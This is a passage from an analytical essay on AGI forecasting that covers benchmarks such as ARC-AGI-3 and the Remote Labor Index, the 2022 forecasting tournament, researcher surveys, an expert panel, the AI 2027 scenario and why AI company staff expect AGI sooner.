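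The dispute is partly about whether to test a model or a complete system. Hendrycks and colleagues think workarounds such as very long prompts hide a model's lack of memory. But an employer wouldn't care where the memory was stored, as long as it still worked after six months.

ARC-AGI-3 has two other weaknesses as a test for AGI. Its efficiency score counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves and still be "efficient". Also, the claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two people solved each one. In one game, only six of twelve players succeeded, so an AI that solves every game has done more than a typical person could.

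### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real, paid freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. The agents receive the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but the success rate still depends heavily on which model a client uses.

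The index has no official threshold for AGI. A score of 100 percent would be too strict, because even a second human freelancer would not match the first on every project. A score of 50 percent would fit the word "most" in OpenAI's charter, but only for work that resembles these projects. Each project starts with a complete brief and ends with a file, whereas many jobs involve working with the same colleagues and customers for months.

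### Verdicts for the best models of December 2026

The strongest public models are now Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Few of the tests have published results for all three, so some of these verdicts rely on slightly older models:

| Criterion | Has AGI arrived? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test of 5 or 15 minutes | Yes, in 2025 | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed with suitable instructions |
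| Turing test without a time limit | Cannot be judged | The strict trial tested only GPT-4-Turbo |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Cannot be judged | No agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks definition, 100% | Probably not | No current model has an official score, and long-term memory is still a weakness |
| ARC-AGI-3, human efficiency | Cannot be judged | Astra falls well short or nearly succeeds, depending on whether added memory counts |
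| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Cannot be judged | The limit on SAT exams in the training data is nearly impossible to check |
| Metaculus, general AI | No | No known demonstration of the robotics condition |
| Remote Labor Index, above 50% | No | The best score is 41.3% |
| OpenAI's charter, including physical work | No | Robots can't replace most manual workers |
| Deutsch's novel explanation | No | No model has clearly met his conditions |

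A developer who predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025 could claim to have been right by choosing the short Turing test. The same forecast would be wrong by the Hendrycks definition and by the Remote Labor Index, where the best score was still in single figures. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by naming the test in advance. Some of the undecided verdicts could also be settled fairly easily, for example by repeating the Turing test on a current model with no time limit.

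### What happens when developers aim at a test

A test is most informative before anyone prepares for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how this can happen even if the test questions stay secret. A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles similar to the public ones. A program checks the answers, the developer trains the model on the correct solutions, and the cycle repeats, possibly for millions of puzzles. After practising on so many similar puzzles, the model hardly needs to learn anything new during the test. The foundation believes that leading models had such practice for ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the correct colours in a puzzle although nobody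 had told it the code.

Training on tasks similar to those in a test can make the test much less informative. Suppose a general system passes 95 percent of the time and a narrow one 10 percent. If both are equally likely at first, a pass raises the chance that the system is general from 50 percent to 90 percent. If training on similar tasks lets narrow systems pass 80 percent of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 54 percent.

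Failing an old test is still useful evidence that AGI has not arrived, even when passing it no longer shows much. In the same invented example, failing lowers the chance that the system is general from 50 percent to 5 percent before the special training, and from 50 percent to 20 percent after it.

Another reason to keep tests fixed is that forecasts can't be checked without them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, before most AGI forecasts come due. If researchers replace each test as soon as AI passes it, a forecaster can never be proved right. Companies can also avoid being proved wrong by choosing a new test whenever AI fails.

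The best compromise is to fix the procedure and the pass mark but change the questions, as schools do with exams. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping questions hidden and refreshing tests every month. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor took another approach in their 2002 bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their terms fix the number of judges, the two-hour interviews and the score needed to pass, but the judges can ask whatever they like.

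## Forecasts from outside the companies

A developer who predicted faster progress than occurred may still have been closer than everyone else. The best comparison is with people who don't build leading AI models and gave probabilities that specific events would happen by fixed dates. Several groups have done so since 2022, and most expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### The 2022 tournament

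Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in forecasting threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier contests, and 89 were experts. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

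By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved on four of them. The Brier scores below treat each result as an event that either happened or didn't:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Brier score, superforecasters | Brier score, experts |
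|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups would have done much better by answering 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. That is about twice the 0.49 that Musk's 2025 forecast gets if "probably" meant 70 percent.

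The experts outscored the superforecasters by 1.9 bits on the Olympiad question and by about 6 bits across all four questions. If the questions were independent, the results would be 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. The real advantage is smaller because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four questions wrong for the same reason.

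Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI, but on climate technology both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

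Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, though there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

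According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success therefore doesn't show that they are the best way to forecast AI. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Extrapolating trends has worked better there, but the trend in METR's time horizons gave forecasts for 2026 that were too low.

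In the tournament, people's accuracy about the near future also seemed unrelated to their views about the distant future. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so these results can't be used to identify the people whose views on AGI deserve most trust.

One question still open is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. In July 2025 Demis Hassabis gave AGI a 50 percent chance within five years. If Bostrom says yes, Hassabis will score 5.6 bits better than the superforecasters, and if he doesn't, they will score one bit better than Hassabis. Hassabis's expected score is higher than theirs if the true chance is above 15 percent. The comparison favours him, since he made his forecast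 almost three years later and may not mean the same thing by AGI as Bostrom does.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Most AI researchers don't run companies and have never published a date for AGI. Surveys reach some of them, and four large ones have asked when there will be even odds of machines outperforming people at all, or nearly all, tasks:

| Survey | Date with even odds | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
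| 2016 | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The dates for 2016 and 2019 come from Zhang and colleagues, and the later ones from Sarma and colleagues. The estimate hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two estimates. The date for full automation of labour moved even further over the same year, from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues report a similar revision on Metaculus, where forecasters once expected AGI in about 50 years and by 2025 expected it in about five, even on the question with a robotics condition.

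Small differences in wording can shift these dates more than a year of AI news does. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked some researchers for the years in which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked others for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Those asked for years gave timelines 57 percent shorter. Researchers with first degrees from Asia also gave timelines about half as long as those with first degrees from North America, and evidence about AI seems unlikely to explain the difference.

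Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, researchers' forecasts for particular tasks moved earlier, but their forecast for AI as a whole did not. The 2016 group gave even odds of an AI-written New York Times bestseller by 2059, while the 2019 group gave even odds by 2034. The expected dates for a Top 40 song and for assembling any LEGO set also moved earlier. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 group, whose combined date for AI as a whole had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the shift could be chance, but they had not brought their date forward, even though AI had got better at writing.

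AI has reached some of the 2016 milestones well before researchers expected. They expected it to write good high-school essays by 2026, and GPT-4 could do so in 2023. They gave even odds of AI matching the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, by about 2050. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The forecast was about 25 years too late, and the tournament's forecast for the Olympiad also erred in that direction. AI has not yet reached another of the milestones, writing a bestseller, so not all of the researchers' forecasts were too late.

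### The expert panel of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters new questions every month and repeats some old ones, which can show how the same people change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey the institute ran from 20 April to 11 May.

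The panel's definition of AGI is one of the most precise in use. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The baseline is how professionals performed in 2025, so the target doesn't rise as people start to use AI.

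The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

News reports tend to quote 2050 without the condition, which makes the experts sound more confident than they were. An 80 percent chance of AGI this century and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all give

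0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Even odds come only at about 2057. This is a rough figure because it combines medians from two separate questions.

These dates are two or three decades later than those of most company leaders, partly because the definition is stricter. The word "every" means that a single occupation in which AI stays mediocre, such as psychotherapy, would delay the date. Shane Legg's minimal AGI, which he gives even odds of arriving by 2028, only has to do what most people can typically do.

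The panel's near-term forecast already looks too slow. Panellists predicted the length of the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI would complete with 80 percent reliability on METR's tests by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so AI had nearly reached both medians with more than seven months to go.

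In the 2025 trend, the 80 percent horizon was roughly a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon. If that ratio still holds, METR's November estimate of about 40 hours at 50 percent reliability implies about eight hours at 80 percent, more than twice the panel's forecast. AI would also have just reached a milestone that the median expert expected by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. But the tasks have changed since the spring, so the true figure could be well above or below eight hours.

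Superforecasters are no longer more sceptical than experts. In 2022 they gave AI progress less than half the probability that experts did, but in 2026 they gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour milestone. In between, the panel's superforecasters also raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 more than its experts did. On a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 over nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

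### Criticism of the panel's questions

The panel's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no slower scenario to choose. A member of the research team replied that "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

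Software progress has supported the reply. Models passed the eight-hour mark on METR's tests in 2026, about four years early. The household robots have advanced more slowly, so a panellist who cares most about physical work could still find the slow scenario too fast.

A second objection did lead to a correction. Experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The first version of the results called this a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but the experts had estimated a share of votes, not the probability of the scenario. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 25 percent while giving "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. The institute changed the wording of its report in December 2025.

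The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake by having people estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. They must still predict the opinions of other panellists, who may be slow to accept that AGI has arrived or may accept it too early.

### AI 2027

Surveys seldom include the reasoning behind the dates they produce. The most detailed forecast from outside the companies is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until 2024. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over all of the company's programming early in 2027, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

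Kokotajlo had made a similar forecast in 2021, in a blog post on what AI would be like up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right, then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he had expected. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. AI propaganda didn't increase in the way he had feared. His record is impressive, but the praise comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*.

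The year in the scenario's title was closer to an early but plausible case than to a best guess, although it is often read as one. The subtitle of the post on Astral Codex Ten was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the median forecast of Eli Lifland, another co-author, was 2030 for an AI that could program better than the best people. If no AI takes over a company's programming in 2027, that will make the scenario wrong but not Lifland's forecast.

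The authors' method is to write down a concrete course of events, wait, measure how fast reality is moving along it, and stretch or shrink the rest accordingly. They did this for the first time in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The parts differed a good deal:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
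|---|---|
| 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | At most about two months |
| AI agents impressive but unreliable, and not widely used as personal assistants | Broadly correct |

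Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category to get 65 percent. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Their assessment of time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 4 percent faster than in a central version of their 2025 model, but only 66 percent as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

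The scenario's worst category was how much AI speeds up research, mostly because of its starting estimate. After the scenario was published, METR released a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools. The AI Futures Project concluded that its figure for early 2025 had been too high, and that by the end of the year AI helped researchers about as much as the scenario had assumed for the start of the year. One of the graders wrote on Second Thoughts that the low grade reflected a change of mind about the level of the speed-up more than about its growth.

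Stretching the scenario is simple arithmetic. It put the start of 2027 about 21 months after publication and the end of 2027 about 33 months after. At 65 percent of the pace these become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

which moves the rise to superintelligence from 2027 to the period between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and this pushed the period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

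### Later, then earlier again

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own dates later during 2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Outside forecasters were also slightly too optimistic about that test of bug fixing. In a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, they predicted a best score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81 percent. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

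Then progress sped up. By the summer of 2026, the authors put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's, and their dates moved earlier again. They had also begun to rely on a different measure, the factor *u* by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the gain, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months, the time until the factor reaches a target *U* is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that a factor of 20 would mean a company no longer needed human programmers. These guesses give 21 months, or spring 2028. The answer changes a lot with the starting point:

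| Present speed-up | Source of the figure | Months until a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Top of the range in a METR study | 33 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |

Kokotajlo's estimate lies between METR's measurement and what Anthropic's employees say about themselves, and his doubling time also draws on surveys of those employees. *AI 2027* is therefore not fully independent of the companies. If their staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, the forecast will include some of that exaggeration.

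METR's assessment of Anthropic in November led Lifland and colleagues to bring their dates forward once more.

The scenario's forecasts for the end of 2026 have had mixed results so far. It predicted that AI would by then make research on better methods 1.9 times as fast. This appears to match METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but that estimate also includes the effects of computing power, and how much of the speedup AI caused is disputed. A central version of the authors' model predicted that AI would complete three-week tasks, or about 120 working hours, with 80 percent reliability. That is about 15 times the eight hours estimated above.

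The forecasts now explicitly assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This makes them clearer but harder to refute, because a missed date could always be blamed on caution or regulation.

### Why insiders give earlier dates

People at the leading companies expect AGI sooner than almost any outside group does. The best data come from Anthropic, which put nearly the same questions to its own staff and to American adults in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

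*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the two groups broadly agreed on what AI could already do, and also agreed that people whose own jobs AI can do should expect higher unemployment. They disagreed about how fast AI will improve and how much time it saves. When the researchers fed the answers into an economic model, those of the median member of the public implied American growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and those of the median employee implied 17.1 percent. Different beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap.

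Employees may know more than outside forecasters because they use unreleased models and see results that the company doesn't publish. They also work with AI far more intensively than most people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that in August AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff and 26 percent of the public said that it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters.

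The strongest evidence for this explanation is that Lifland and colleagues moved their dates towards Anthropic's after METR reviewed some of the company's internal data and confirmed that progress had sped up. However, Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, argues in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, that someone very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to join a company that is spending heavily on them. This self-selection also applies to people who are pessimistic about safety. Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity,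 and anyone who takes a job there because of that fear must expect AI to become very powerful.

If 39 percent of all potential employees expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and joining the company changed nobody's mind, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as doubters to work there for this effect to produce a staff with 91 percent believers. That ratio seems high, but the company doesn't recruit from the general public. If 70 percent of the engineers and researchers it might hire already expected such a discovery, a ratio of about four would be enough, which is quite plausible.

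Academics are more skeptical. Barfield reports a survey by an American association of AI researchers in which more than three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This could reflect the same sorting in reverse, with doubters staying at universities. The survey also contradicts an early date less directly than it seems to, because companies can change their approach. Since the survey, they have relied increasingly on training models to reason and to act as agents.

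Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Barfield that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Forecasting early dates helps them raise money and attract staff, which could explain much of what chief executives say in public. But employees who answered the staff survey probably didn't misstate their beliefs for commercial reasons, since one person's answer to an internal poll doesn't raise the share price.

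Money can still shape sincere beliefs. Nolan says Anthropic's staff include people hoping to profit from the share sale, and people like to believe that their shares will become very valuable. Kokotajlo's case suggests that money isn't the whole explanation. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result, and he still gives early dates. Commercial motives don't always favour early dates either, since Yann LeCun has a company to promote and gives late ones.

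Anthropic's survey can't separate these explanations. Under all three, staff would expect faster progress than the public, and each group answered only once, the staff after they had joined, seen the internal models and received shares. The samples also differ. A polling firm recruited 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted them to match the population, while the 1,334 employees answered an unweighted internal poll. The public could answer "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12 to 21 percent who did so on each question. Employees are probably also younger, better educated and more technical than the average American, and those differences alone could produce some of the gap.

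The expert panel offers a slightly better comparison, because its members all know a lot about AI. In 2025, its organisers saw no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. That counts against the idea that working in industry is enough to make someone expect AGI early. But "industry" includes many companies that don't train leading models, so little can be inferred about the few hundred people who have seen the most advanced systems.

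The Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when the staff answered in August. Its proof since then doesn't settle the question, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but it makes the 91 percent figure look closer to the truth than the 39 percent. Public expectations had also begun to rise by late September, when the pollsters repeated the question with a new sample and 44 percent expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*.

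A company could learn much more by asking job applicants for their forecasts and asking them again a year later. Rejected applicants would be especially useful, because they were keen enough to apply but have neither company shares nor inside information. If new employees' forecasts moved earlier while rejected applicants' forecasts stayed the same, self-selection could not explain the change. To separate the effect of inside information from that of owning shares, the company would then have to follow people who leave and sell their shares.
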